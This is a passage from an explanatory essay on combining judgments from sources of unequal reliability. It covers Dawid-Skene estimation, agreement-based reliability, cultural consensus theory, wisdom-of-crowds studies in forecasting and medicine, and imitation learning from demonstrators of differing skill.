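| After two | 0.891 | 0.806 |
| After three | 0.893 | 0.804 |
| Eventually | 0.900 | 0.800 |

The majority vote overrates Ben and Cal, because each gets credit for a wrong answer whenever somebody else makes the same mistake. The partial credit corrects this. If step 3 instead picked a single answer to each question, it would always pick the majority's, and Ben and Cal would stay at 0.84.

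The procedure is an example of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, so no round makes the observed answers less probable under the model. However, Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) point out in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that EM often stops at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, and that a majority vote can be a poor starting point. Dawid and Skene were therefore only partly right to call it a "slow but sure way" of finding the best-fitting values.

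An imitator might do something similar without anyone programming the steps. Suppose it has to predict Cal's answer after seeing that Ann and Ben both said yes. The odds that yes is correct are then 36 to 1, or about 97%. Cal is right 80% of the time, so the best prediction is a 78% chance that he says yes. Estimating the truth first is a natural way to reach that number. But training rewards the imitator for predicting 78%, which takes Cal's mistakes into account. Even if the network contains the 97% estimate, it will still output 78% when asked what Cal would say.

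### Recovering reliability from three people

For three people, a little algebra gives the reliabilities directly. If yes is +1 and no is −1, the product of two people's answers is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. Let $c_{12}$ be the average of that product for persons 1 and 2 over many questions. We assume that half the right answers are yes and that each person is as reliable when the right answer is yes as when it is no.

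Person $i$'s answer equals $y\,e_i$, where $y$ is the right answer and $e_i$ is +1 if the person is right and −1 if wrong. Multiplying two people's answers makes the unknown truth disappear, because $y^2=1$ whether $y$ is +1 or −1:

$$x_1x_2=(y\,e_1)(y\,e_2)=e_1e_2$$

The average of $e_i$ is $p_i-(1-p_i)=2p_i-1$, which is zero for a coin flipper and one for somebody who is always right. By conditional independence, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

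$$c_{12}=(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$$

The same holds for the other two pairs. Multiplying the two averages that involve person 1 and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves only person 1's reliability:

$$\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}=(2p_1-1)^2$$

Ann agrees with Ben on 74% of questions and with Cal on 74%, while Ben and Cal agree with each other on 68%. The average products are therefore 0.48, 0.48 and 0.36. For Ann, $0.48\times0.48/0.36=0.64$, whose square root is 0.8, so $p=0.9$. For Ben, $0.48\times0.36/0.48=0.36$, whose square root is 0.6, so $p=0.8$. The same calculation gives $p=0.8$ for Cal, so we can estimate all three reliabilities without knowing any of the right answers.

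Two people wouldn't be enough, because Ann and Ben would also agree 74% of the time if each were right about 85% of the time. The method also fails if the other two people are guessing, because their agreement beyond chance averages zero and the formula divides by it. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) uses the same fact to combine programs that search particle-collider data. Random noise has no expected correlation with anything, so a strong correlation between two programs is good evidence that both are accurate, provided their errors are independent.

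The estimates also need many questions. With 100 questions, chance typically moves each average product by about 0.09. If Ben and Cal's average product came out as 0.27 or 0.45 instead of 0.36, with the other two unchanged, Ann's estimated reliability would be 96% or 86%, respectively. With 10,000 questions, the typical error is a tenth as large.

Parisi and colleagues extend the identity to any number of judges. They look for one number per judge so that the product of any two judges' numbers is as close as possible to the observed correlation between them. They also allow judges to be better at recognizing a yes than a no, and the method then recovers the average of the two accuracies. If the right answers are not evenly split between yes and no, all the numbers shrink by the same factor. This doesn't change the judges' ranking, but if 90% of the right answers were yes and nobody corrected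 for it, Ann would appear to be right 74% of the time instead of 90%.

Their combined vote uses weights proportional to $2p_i-1$, which approximate the optimal weights well when everyone's accuracy is close to chance but undervalue very good judges. With Ann at 90% and four people at 60%, Ann gets a weight of 0.8 and the others get 0.2 each, so the four together can tie with her, although the optimal rule would always follow Ann. The researchers therefore also recommend using the vote as a starting point for EM, where they found that it worked better than a majority vote.

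### The mirror solution

The formula gives the square of $2p_1-1$, so Ann's value could be +0.8 or −0.8. In the negative case, Ann is right 10% of the time, Ben and Cal are right 20% of the time, and every answer we took to be right is wrong. This mirror solution gives each possible pattern of answers the same probability as the positive solution does, and therefore the same agreement between every pair, so more questions can't rule it out.

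Something other than the answers has to exclude the mirror solution. Parisi and colleagues suggest assuming that most judges are better than chance. Starting EM from the majority vote relies on a similar assumption, since starting from the reverse would lead to the mirror solution. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, also start from the majority vote. They argue that a flip would probably happen only if more than half the labels were wrong, and that the data would then be uninformative anyway.

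Estimating reliability from agreement assumes that people are right more often than not over the whole set of questions. This is reasonable for labeling photographs, where most people recognize a dog. It is less reasonable for a subject on which most people share a misconception, because the few who know better then look unreliable. The assumption still allows a minority to be right on particular questions.

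Questions with three or more possible answers can remove the mirror solution. For example, two groups of three people might answer questions that each have three options. In the knowledgeable group, everyone is right two-thirds of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. In the hopeless group, everyone always picks a wrong option at random. In both groups, any two members agree on half the questions. But the three knowledgeable people give three different answers on one question in nine, while the hopeless people never do, because they only choose between the two wrong options.

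Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, prove a general version of this. If there are at least three options and at least three people's reliabilities differ from chance, the pattern of agreement determines everyone's reliability, even if nobody beats random guessing. The proof assumes conditional independence and that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options. The second assumption fails when many people share the same misconception.

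### Richer models of error

One number per person is often too crude a measure of reliability. A cautious doctor may report a disease only when the signs are obvious, and a nervous one may report it at the slightest hint. They could have the same overall accuracy, but a positive report from the cautious doctor is much stronger evidence. Dawid and Skene's full model therefore uses a confusion matrix for each person, a table of how often the person gives each answer for each possible truth. If the cautious doctor reports the disease in 60% of patients who have it and 5% of those who don't, a positive report multiplies the odds of disease by 12, while a negative report divides them by only about 2.4.

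The same distinction is useful for sources that list several facts at once. One website may leave out some of a book's authors, while another adds people who didn't write it. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao et al., 2012) gives each source separate rates for false additions and omissions. An omission by a source that often leaves authors out is then only weak evidence against an author whom a careful source lists.

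Questions also differ in difficulty. Whitehill and colleagues proposed a model in 2009 in which the log-odds of a right answer are a person's ability multiplied by the question's ease. Somebody who is right 90% of the time on ordinary questions would be right only about 63% of the time on questions a quarter as easy. As questions get harder, everyone's chance of being right approaches 50%, and the weight given to their answers approaches zero. This avoids penalizing a person heavily for missing a question that nearly everybody finds hard.

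Older models from educational testing, called item response models, subtract difficulty from ability instead. Someone with low ability can then do worse than a coin flip on a hard yes/no question, so these models can represent a trick question that fools weak students but not strong ones. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) combines these ideas with Dawid and Skene's. Besides difficulty, it estimates how sharply each question separates good raters from bad ones and how easily people can guess the answer.

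Someone might also be excellent at identifying ducks and hopeless with sparrows. *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder et al., 2010) describes each person labeling images by several numbers instead of one, so that the model can distinguish kinds of expertise as well as amounts. The same idea applies to demonstrators, who may be skilled in some situations and not in others.

Each parameter added to the model must be estimated from the same answers, and some are much harder to estimate than others. Wullschleger and colleagues fitted item response models to six collections of human-labeled data twice, once with the right answers and once without. People's estimated abilities, which matter most for deciding whom to trust, were nearly the same both times in all but one collection. Estimates of question difficulty matched less well, and estimates of how easily people could guess an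 answer matched worst.

### When the hidden answer is a shared belief

Anthropologists developed nearly the same mathematics for a different purpose. A researcher studying an unfamiliar culture asks people questions without knowing the answers or who knows them best. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) introduced a way to estimate both, now called cultural consensus theory. They assume that a person either knows the answer or guesses at random, and define competence as the probability of knowing it. For true/false questions, competence equals $2p-1$, and they estimate it from how often pairs of people agree.

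In a test of the method, 41 students answered 40 true/false general-knowledge questions whose answers the researchers knew. Competence estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with competence calculated from the answer key. The weighted answers were right on 39 of the 40 questions, while the average student got about 30 right. The one error was on the false statement that the star of the film *Spartacus* was named Burton, which most of the students thought was true.

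They then repeated the analysis with only four students, two strong and two weak. The method got 37 questions right and each strong student got 36, so the group beat its best member by one question, which could easily be luck.

Outside such tests, the theory is used to estimate which answers members of a culture would count as correct, which may not be true. The overview *Cultural consensus theory* calls these the "culturally appropriate or correct answers." If everyone in a village believes that a certain illness is contagious, "contagious" counts as the right answer, even if a doctor would disagree. The most competent person is the one who knows best what the village believes.

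For some questions, the researcher wants to know what people agree on. Romney and colleagues describe a study in which Boster walked Aguaruna people through gardens in Peru and asked them to name the varieties of manioc growing there. People who agreed more with others also gave more consistent answers when he asked them again, which suggests that agreement reflected knowledge. A plant's local name, like the meaning of a sentence, is whatever people agree it is. The calculation is the same for questions whose answers don't depend on agreement, such as whether an illness is contagious.

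The theory includes a check on its assumptions. If everyone's answers reflect one shared set of beliefs, a single factor should explain most of the agreement between people. A second large factor would suggest two groups with different beliefs. In the student test, the main factor was about five times as large as the next. But the check can't detect a false consensus, because a shared belief can be wrong, as the Spartacus question shows.

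### Measured gains over a plain vote

Wullschleger and colleagues compared Dawid and Skene's full model with majority voting on their six collections of human labels, all of which have expert answers to check against. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of each category's members that a method finds and the share of its labels for that category that are right.

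| What people labeled | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genres of music clips | 4 | 0.694 | 0.771 |
| Photos of similar-looking animals | 5 | 0.812 | 0.843 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 6 | 0.889 | 0.915 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 10 | 0.917 | 0.929 |
| Small photos, many labels each | 51 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Small photos, few labels each | 3 | 0.912 | 0.908 |

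The gain almost vanished for the photos with 51 labels each. People labeled these photos correctly about 95% of the time on average, so a plain vote over 51 labels left little to correct. Where photos had only three labels each, the model did slightly worse than the vote. Those labelers were right 82% of the time on average and differed little in accuracy, so there was less to gain from telling them apart.

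For the music clips, a much simpler method did better than Dawid and Skene's. It repeatedly weights people by how often they agree with the current consensus, and it scored 0.796. It probably did better because a full confusion matrix for ten genres has 90 adjustable numbers per person, while the average person labeled only 67 clips. The animal photos had 15 categories, and so 210 numbers per person, but the average person labeled about 2,600 photos. Dawid and Skene's method beat the simpler one on those photos, 0.843 to 0.823. Modeling people's particular confusions is worthwhile only if they have labeled enough items to estimate them.

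Simulations can show larger gains because their errors are independent by design. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulates 12 people labeling 1,500 items. Five are experts, five are mediocre, and two are wrong at least half the time. Dawid and Skene's model beat the majority vote by six to seven percentage points. Removing the two bad labelers roughly halved that gain. A simpler reliability-weighted vote barely improved on the majority vote, and gave identical results with three people per item. The paper attributes this gap between the two methods to the model's fuller description of each person's errors. But the main simulation seems to give each person a single accuracy. If so, one well-chosen weight per person would be enough, and the simpler method may just have used poor weights.

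These comparisons don't show whether the weighted answers beat the best person's. Rozza and colleagues made that comparison with language models in place of people. They gave nine small models 1,560 questions, mostly multiple choice, on school science, everyday situations, law and other subjects, plus some arithmetic word problems. They estimated each model's reliability from agreement on half the questions and tested the weighted vote on the other half.

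| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 75.0% |
| Majority vote | 63.0% |
| Weights from agreement, one answer per model | 72.3% |
| Weights from an answer key, one answer per model | 73.0% |
| Equal weights, eight samples per model | 71.4% |
| Weights from agreement, eight samples per model | 76.9% |
| Weights from an answer key, eight samples per model | 76.2% |

Weights estimated from agreement worked about as well as weights calculated from the answer key. But with one answer per model, neither kind of weighting matched the best model. The combined answers beat the best model only when the researchers drew eight samples from each model and counted how often each answer came up, which preserves information about a model's second choices. The lead was then 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.6).

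Most of that lead came from the arithmetic problems. The best model overall answered only 57.5% of them correctly, while a model that was weak on most other subjects answered 74.2% correctly. On two large sets of multiple-choice questions, where the best model overall was also the best on the subject, the weighted vote performed about as well as that model. The weights predict this result, since a group can add little to its best member on subjects where the other members know little that the best one doesn't.

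Weighting the votes recovered many correct answers that a plain majority vote missed. On about a third of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but that answer did not get the most votes outright. The majority vote was right on 6% of these questions, through lucky ties, while the weighted vote with eight samples was right on 55.5%. One of the nine models had an estimated reliability of 23%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so its votes counted slightly against the answers it chose.

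The weighted vote's probability estimates were much less trustworthy than its answers. On average, it gave its chosen answer a 99.1% probability of being right, but that answer was right only 76.9% of the time. The calculation treats a model's eight samples as independent evidence and assumes that different models err independently, but the nine models agreed on wrong answers more often than independence would predict.

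## When human crowds beat their best member

Like the nine language models in that experiment, people often make the same mistakes as each other. Researchers have studied how accurate combined human judgments are for more than a century. Numerical guesses are the simplest case, because a mathematical identity gives the exact amount a group gains by averaging.

### The error of an average

Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 104, 97 and 101. Their average is 100.67, which misses by 0.67, while the closest guess misses by 1. Let $g_i$ be the guesses, $\bar g$ their average and $T$ the truth. Then

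$$(\bar g-T)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i-T)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2$$

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the guesses. This follows from writing each error $g_i-T$ as $(g_i-\bar g)+(\bar g-T)$, squaring it, and averaging over the guesses. The cross terms add up to zero because the guesses' deviations from their average cancel.

This table compares the three guesses with a second group whose members miss by the same amounts, but all in the same direction.

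| Guesses | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average | Squared error of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104, 97, 101 | 8.67 | 8.22 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 104, 103, 101 | 8.67 | 1.56 | 7.11 | 1 |

The average beats the best guess exactly when the spread is larger than the difference between the average squared error and the best guess's squared error. Here that difference is 7.67, so the average beats the best guess in the first group but not in the second. If everybody guesses on the same side of the truth, the average can't beat the best guess, because it is farther from the truth than the closest guess.

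The same condition holds over many questions if we average each quantity over them. It becomes simpler when people's errors are independent and average out to zero. A group of $n$ people then beats its best member if the others' mean squared errors average less than $n+1$ times the best member's. In a group of three, averaging helps as long as the other two people's errors are less than twice as large as the best member's. Shared errors make the condition harder to meet.

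The identity is known as the diversity prediction theorem, and some people take it to mean that a more diverse crowd is more accurate. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, object that the spread can't change on its own. If the person who guessed 104 had guessed 110, the spread would have risen from 8.2 to 29.6, but the average would have missed by 2.67 instead of 0.67. They found that a wider spread went with a larger crowd error in economists' forecasts of US economic output.

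### Which member the crowd has to beat

Beating the average member is the easiest test. The identity guarantees that the squared error of the crowd's average is never larger than the mean squared error of its members. It doesn't guarantee that the crowd's average beats most members. In one forecast that Reia and Fontanari examined, 85% of the 39 economists did better than the crowd's average, because four others were wildly wrong. The median always does at least as well as half the group. If the truth lies above the median, for example, everyone who guessed below the median is farther away.

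Crowds often beat the member whom someone would have picked in advance as the best. This is a harder test, and a practical one, because relying on that member is the alternative to using a crowd. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014), in *The wisdom of select crowds*, note that an average is often more accurate than the person whom the group regards as most knowledgeable. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, groups of doctors from outside a specialty diagnosed cases in it more accurately than individual specialists did. But crowds have this advantage partly because people have difficulty picking the best member.

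An imitator has to beat the member who turns out to be best over all the test questions. This is an even harder standard, because that person can be identified only in hindsight.

The most famous demonstration of a crowd's accuracy comes from a contest at a livestock fair to guess an ox's weight. In 1907 the British scientist Francis Galton analyzed 787 guesses from the contest. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022) reports that the median guess was 0.8% too high and the mean was exactly right. But with one ox, nobody can tell a skilled judge from a lucky one, so the contest can't show whether the crowd would have beaten the best judge over many animals. The crowd also had some expertise, since most entrants were probably butchers and farmers, and the sixpence ticket probably discouraged people who knew nothing about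 cattle.

### Are the successes typical?

*Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (Fontanari et al., 2020) argues that crowds owe their reputation to selective attention, since people retell the successes and forget the failures. In one set of experiments, people estimated the number of candies in a jar, the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. The average guess was off by 16.5%, 1.8% and 28.4%, respectively, while the best individual guesses were off by 0.9%, 0.4% and 2%.

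In their larger studies, Siqueira Neto and Fontanari used the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of professional economic forecasters. They treated 15,455 forecasts as separate contests, with an average of 35 economists in each.

| Who made the forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| The winner of each contest | 15% |
| The crowd, by mean or median | about 20% |
| An economist chosen at random | about 22% |
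| A standard statistical forecasting model | 31% |

The crowd has a real but small advantage over a randomly chosen economist. Even the winners missed by 15%, which suggests that much of the error came from events hardly anyone foresaw, and averaging can't remove that kind of error.

The critics' most striking figure doesn't show whether any one economist outperformed the crowd over the years. Reia and Fontanari found that the average beat every economist in only 1.7% of 8,650 of these contests, but the winner changes from one contest to the next and is often lucky. In the opening example of Ann, Ben and Cal, the averaged answer came closest on only one of the three questions, yet it beat all three people overall. Reia and Fontanari also simulated economists whose errors were independent and averaged zero, which are ideal conditions for a crowd, and the crowd still beat all of them only 16.3%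 of the time. The gap between 1.7% and 16.3% does show that real economists' errors cancel much less than ideal ones would.

*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* supports this reply with more than 500,000 responses from nearly 2,000 people. The crowd's advantage over individuals varied a great deal from question to question. But the crowd performed more consistently than individuals did, so it scored considerably better across a full set of questions.

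Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, accepts that simple averages often bring modest gains, but argues that the gain depends on who is in the crowd and how their answers are combined. To test this, he asked 15 language models for the probabilities of events, fitted weights to their forecasts on 160 older questions, and tried the weighted combination on 94 newer ones. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, was 0.241. That beat all 15 models and their plain average, which scored 0.313. However, answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and all 15 models did worse than that. Beating the best of them therefore took very little skill, and some of the gain may have come from making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

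### Pooled diagnoses against the best doctor

Medical images allow a better test, because many doctors can judge the same image and researchers can later check whether the patient had the disease. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists. Each radiologist had decided, without seeing the others' opinions, whether to recall the patient for more tests. The researchers repeatedly drew random groups of up to 15 radiologists and combined their decisions.

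The researchers tried three rules for combining radiologists' votes. One followed the majority. Another recalled a patient when the share of votes for recall passed a threshold, which they set using mammograms with known outcomes. The third did the same but gave more accurate radiologists more weight. On average, all three rules beat the best radiologist in the group, finding more cancers and raising fewer false alarms. The weighted rule was slightly more accurate overall than the other two. Most of the benefit came from a group's first nine members.

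The average radiologist recalled 76.2% of the patients with cancer and 33.6% of those without it. A group of five could adjust its threshold for recall to find 86.1% of cancers with about the same rate of false alarms, or to cut false alarms to 22.6% while finding about as many cancers as one radiologist. If five average radiologists made independent errors, a simple majority would find about 91% of cancers with a false alarm rate of 21%. The actual groups fell short because radiologists tend to find the same images difficult.

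This is good evidence that pooling can beat a group's best member, but the best member of a small random group may not be exceptional. The best of five radiologists typically ranks around the top sixth of all 101. An imitator trained on all 101 would have to beat the best of them, which is a harder test.

Pooling also fails when the members' abilities differ too much. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues showed this in their 2016 paper *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, using data on breast and skin cancer. Combined decisions beat the best doctor when the doctors were about equally accurate, but did worse when one was much better than the rest. *Diagnoses*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the study, names accuracy as a key criterion for assembling groups of doctors. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of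 reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports the same pattern for images of the lower spine.

The vote weights in the previous section explain why. If three doctors make errors independently, the best is right 90% of the time, and the other two are as accurate as each other, a majority vote beats the best doctor only when the other two are each right more than 75% of the time. If they are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 86.8% of the time.

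Patient Safety Learning's *Collective intelligence can help reduce medical misdiagnoses* describes a study of 1,333 cases in which pooling ten people's diagnoses raised accuracy from 46% to 76%. The 46% is the average for single diagnosticians, so this comparison doesn't show whether the group beat its best member.

### Choosing judges by their record

When abilities differ widely, a small group of the best judges can be used instead of everybody. Mannes, Soll and Larrick tested this in simulations and on 90 existing datasets. They ranked people by past accuracy and averaged the judgments of the top five, which gave very accurate results in a wide range of settings.

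Averaging a few experts can be more accurate than relying on one expert or averaging the whole crowd. Suppose a crowd contains five experts with a mean squared error of 4 and 15 novices with a mean squared error of 36, and all their errors are independent and average zero. The mean squared error is 4 for a single expert, 1.4 for the average of the whole crowd, and 0.8 for the average of the five experts. Averaging a small group also reduces the harm from mistaking a novice for an expert. A novice chosen alone gives an error of 36, but a group of four experts and one novice gives 2.1.

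But a person's own accuracy may be the wrong measure, because someone who always agrees with the crowd adds nothing to it. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) instead measures each person's contribution, which is how much worse the crowd's score is without that person's forecasts. It keeps only people with positive contributions and weights their forecasts by contribution.

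The scores run from 0 to 100. Suppose nine people give an event an 80% chance, one person says 20%, and the event doesn't happen. Including the dissenter moves the average from 80% to 74% and raises the crowd's score from 36 to 45. If the event does happen, including the dissenter lowers the score from 96 to 93. A person therefore contributes most by being right when the rest of the crowd is badly wrong, and adds very little by agreeing with a crowd that is already right.

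Budescu and Chen tested the method on 1,233 volunteers' forecasts of almost 200 current events. It beat both a plain average and an average weighted by each person's own accuracy. They confirmed the result with professional economic forecasts from the European Central Bank. The volunteers' self-reported education, forecasting experience, news reading and knowledge of each subject were at most weakly related to their contributions.

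The Good Judgment Project gave the method a larger trial. It was one of five university-based teams in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research program ran from 2011 to 2015. *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model* (Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues) reports that the tournament posed more than 500 questions and that the project eliminated the other four teams after the second year. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) used tournament results to show that contribution weights could also identify expertise in geopolitical forecasting. These comparisons are mostly between ways of combining forecasts, so they are stronger evidence that good weights improve a crowd than that the crowd beats its best forecaster.

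Budescu and Chen cite two reviews of a method that weights experts by their results on test questions whose answers the analyst already knows. In those reviews, the weighted combination generally beat both the plain average and the best expert. Like the other methods based on past performance, this one needs an answer key, which an imitator doesn't have.

### Finding good judges without an answer key

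Agreement can reveal reliability if people are right more often than not. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) tested a simple version of this idea on four sets of human decisions by calculating how often each person agreed with the others, on average, without estimating the right answers.

They measured how closely people's ranking by agreement matched their ranking by accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect match.

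| Task | People | Cases | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer in mammograms | 101 | 155 | 0.56 |
| Skin cancer in images | 40 | 108 | 0.83 |
| Geopolitical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project | 90 | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 | 1,000 | 0.84 |

About 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to identify good judges reliably. Good judges made similar decisions, while poor judges were wrong in many different ways. Groups of three whose members usually agreed also made better majority decisions than groups whose members often disagreed. This is consistent with the value of cancelling errors, since people in these data agreed mainly because they were accurate.

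But people who agreed more with others were more likely to be right only on cases where the majority was right. Choosing people by similarity therefore finds those who are good at ordinary cases but misses those who can correct the crowd. Budescu and Chen's contribution measure gives the latter high scores, but it requires known outcomes. Without outcomes, a well-informed dissenter and a badly informed one can look the same. Asking people to predict others' answers can help tell them apart.

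### When the more confident person is wrong

Confidence is another signal available without an answer key. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired people who had worked alone and used the more confident partner's answer to each question. He first adjusted the confidence ratings so that habitually confident people wouldn't always prevail. In the table, the "better partner" is the one with more right answers overall, so that person can still score lower on some kinds of question.

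| Task | Better partner | Other partner | More confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which display contains the odd item | 67.8% | 67.0% | 69.9% |
| Which line is longer, when most people are right | 81.6% | 80.6% | 85.0% |
| Which line is longer, when most people are wrong | 25.0% | 26.3% | 17.1% |
| Which shape is larger, when most people are right | 83.3% | 84.6% | 86.7% |
| Which shape is larger, when most people are wrong | 28.1% | 24.1% | 22.5% |

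In the first task, the more confident answers were more accurate than the better partner's in 18 of the 19 pairs, although the partners never communicated. Using the answers of the most confident of three people raised accuracy to 71.9%. The partners were almost equally skilled, and the medical studies also found that combining judgments worked best among people of similar skill. Hasan and Trueblood (2022), in *The Wisdom of the Confident Crowd in Medical Image Decision-making*, found that a similar rule helped both students and medical professionals recognize cancer cells. They showed each person every image twice and kept the more confident answer.

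On questions that mislead most people, the same rule did worse than either partner. Koriat's explanation is that people answer by bringing to mind a few considerations, and feel confident when these agree. Because people draw on much the same considerations, they tend to be more confident in popular answers. Someone who is sure that Norway's capital is Oslo rather than Copenhagen is probably right. But when people choose between Canberra and Sydney as Australia's capital, the more confident person is more likely to be wrong, because Sydney is so familiar.

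Choosing the less confident answer would have worked better on the misleading questions, but nobody can identify those questions from confidence alone. An imitator that learned from people's wording would have the same difficulty. If it gave more weight to firmly stated answers, it would often favor the popular answer even more, including when that answer is wrong.

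## Weighting each demonstrator where that demonstrator is skilled

As the tax-law example showed, even an exact copy of the record can beat every demonstrator if people mostly write about what they know. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection.

### When specialists write most of the text

Suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones, and the reverse is true of a doctor. Each scores 60% on a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions. An imitator under plain sampling is right 78% of the time if each person wrote 80% of the text in their own field and the other wrote the rest ($0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.3$), but only 42% of the time if each wrote 20%, which is worse than either person.

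A lower temperature makes both results more extreme. If each person always answers a given question the same way, an imitator at temperature zero repeats the answer of whoever wrote more about it. It then scores 90% when specialists write most of the text in their own fields and 30% when they don't.

To get the general condition for two demonstrators, let $r_a(x)$ and $r_b(x)$ be their average scores on question $x$. Let $g_a(x)$ and $g_b(x)$ be their shares of the text about it, which add up to one. The imitator's score on the question is $g_a r_a+g_b r_b$. Subtracting each person's own score and averaging over the test questions gives

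$$R_{\text{imitator}}-R_a=\mathbb{E}[g_b(r_b-r_a)],\qquad R_{\text{imitator}}-R_b=\mathbb{E}[g_a(r_a-r_b)]$$

The imitator beats both people if both differences are positive. Adding them together gives the condition that Abreu and colleagues prove is necessary:

$$\mathbb{E}[(r_a-r_b)(g_a-g_b)]>0$$

In words, people must tend to write a larger share of the text where they are better than the other person. This isn't sufficient, because the sum can be positive while one of the two differences is negative. Since the shares add up to one, we can also write the imitator's score as

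$$R_{\text{imitator}}=\frac{R_a+R_b}{2}+\frac12\,\mathbb{E}[(r_a-r_b)(g_a-g_b)]$$

The better person's score is above the average of the two by half the gap between them. So the imitator beats both people exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[(r_a-r_b)(g_a-g_b)]>|R_a-R_b|$$

In the example, the left side is $0.6\times0.6=0.36$ and the gap is zero, so the imitator gains 0.18 over the shared score of 0.60.

The gap matters when one person is better overall. Suppose the lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 70% of medical ones, while the doctor is right on 30% and 80%. Their overall scores are 80% and 55%. If each wrote 80% of the text in their own field, the left side is 0.21, which is positive but smaller than the gap of 0.25. The imitator then scores 78%, less than the 80% it would get by copying the lawyer on everything. If each wrote 90% of the text in their own field, the left side rises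 to 0.28 and the imitator scores 81.5%, slightly more than the lawyer.

The shares depend on how much people write as well as what they write about. In the original example, suppose the lawyer spends 80% of her effort on law and the doctor spends 20% of his on it, but he writes ten times as much in total. The lawyer then supplies only 29% of the legal text, and the imitator is right on 47% of legal questions. The same problem would arise in a subject that mostly attracts writers with mistaken theories, since the people who understand it might see little reason to write about it.

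Abreu and colleagues tested skill selection in their artificial world of fictional people and countries. They divided its facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each simulated expert a different accuracy in each cluster. Every expert knew the same share of the facts overall, either 1% or 10%. When a fact came up, an expert with accuracy $s$ in its cluster wrote it down with probability $\alpha s+(1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha=1$, experts never wrote about clusters they knew nothing about. At $\alpha=0.8$, they still wrote down a fifth of the facts that came up in those clusters, all incorrectly.

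With enough experts, the trained model answered almost every question correctly, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Its accuracy rose as $\alpha$ approached 1.

The model always gave its most likely answer, so some of this gain probably came from cancelling scattered errors. Suppose there are 1,000 experts, of whom ten know everything about a cluster and the rest know nothing. At $\alpha=0.8$, ten experts write the correct answer and about 198 write a false one. Sampling from these answers would be right about 5% of the time. But if the false answers are spread evenly over 40 possibilities, each appears about five times, so choosing the most common answer gives the correct one, which appears ten times.

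The researchers recommend skill selection for subjects on which non-experts share misconceptions, but this experiment again gave the experts independent false beliefs. If the 990 experts who didn't know the cluster had all believed the same falsehood, the right answer would have won only if $\alpha$ had been above 0.99, meaning almost all of them kept quiet about the falsehood.

### Estimating skill in each situation

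Demonstrators don't always stick to what they do well, but an imitator can sometimes estimate who is skilled at what. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) introduced ILEED, a method that needs records showing who took each action, but no ratings, rankings or scores. Dawid and Skene's method also learns reliability from unlabeled answers, but it compares people's answers to the same questions. Two chess players or two robot operators may rarely face exactly the same situation, so ILEED uses a neural network to recognize which situations call for similar skills.

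The network describes each situation $s$ by a short list of numbers, $f(s)$, that represent how much each skill matters there. Another list, $\omega_i$, represents how good demonstrator $i$ is at each skill. The demonstrator's skill in that situation is

$$\rho_i(s)=\sigma\big(f(s)\cdot\omega_i\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The dot means that we multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add up the results, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. ILEED then treats the demonstrator as a mixture of an ideal player and a random one. If $\pi^*(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the ideal player takes action $a$, and there are $|A|$ possible actions, the demonstrator takes it with probability

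$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

For continuous actions such as the movements of a robot arm, low skill instead means a wider spread around the ideal movement.

The ideal policy and the demonstrators' skills are both unknown at the start, so ILEED estimates them together, adjusting both to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Ordinary imitation is the special case in which every demonstrator's skill is 1, so every recorded action is treated as coming from the ideal policy.

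The formula also determines how much the imitator learns from each action. Suppose there are four possible actions, and the current estimate is that the ideal player takes one of them half the time. If someone with a skill of 0.9 takes that action, the probability that it was the ideal player's choice rather than a random one is 95%. For someone with a skill of 0.1, the probability is 18%. The imitator therefore learns about five times as much from the action when the more skilled person takes it.

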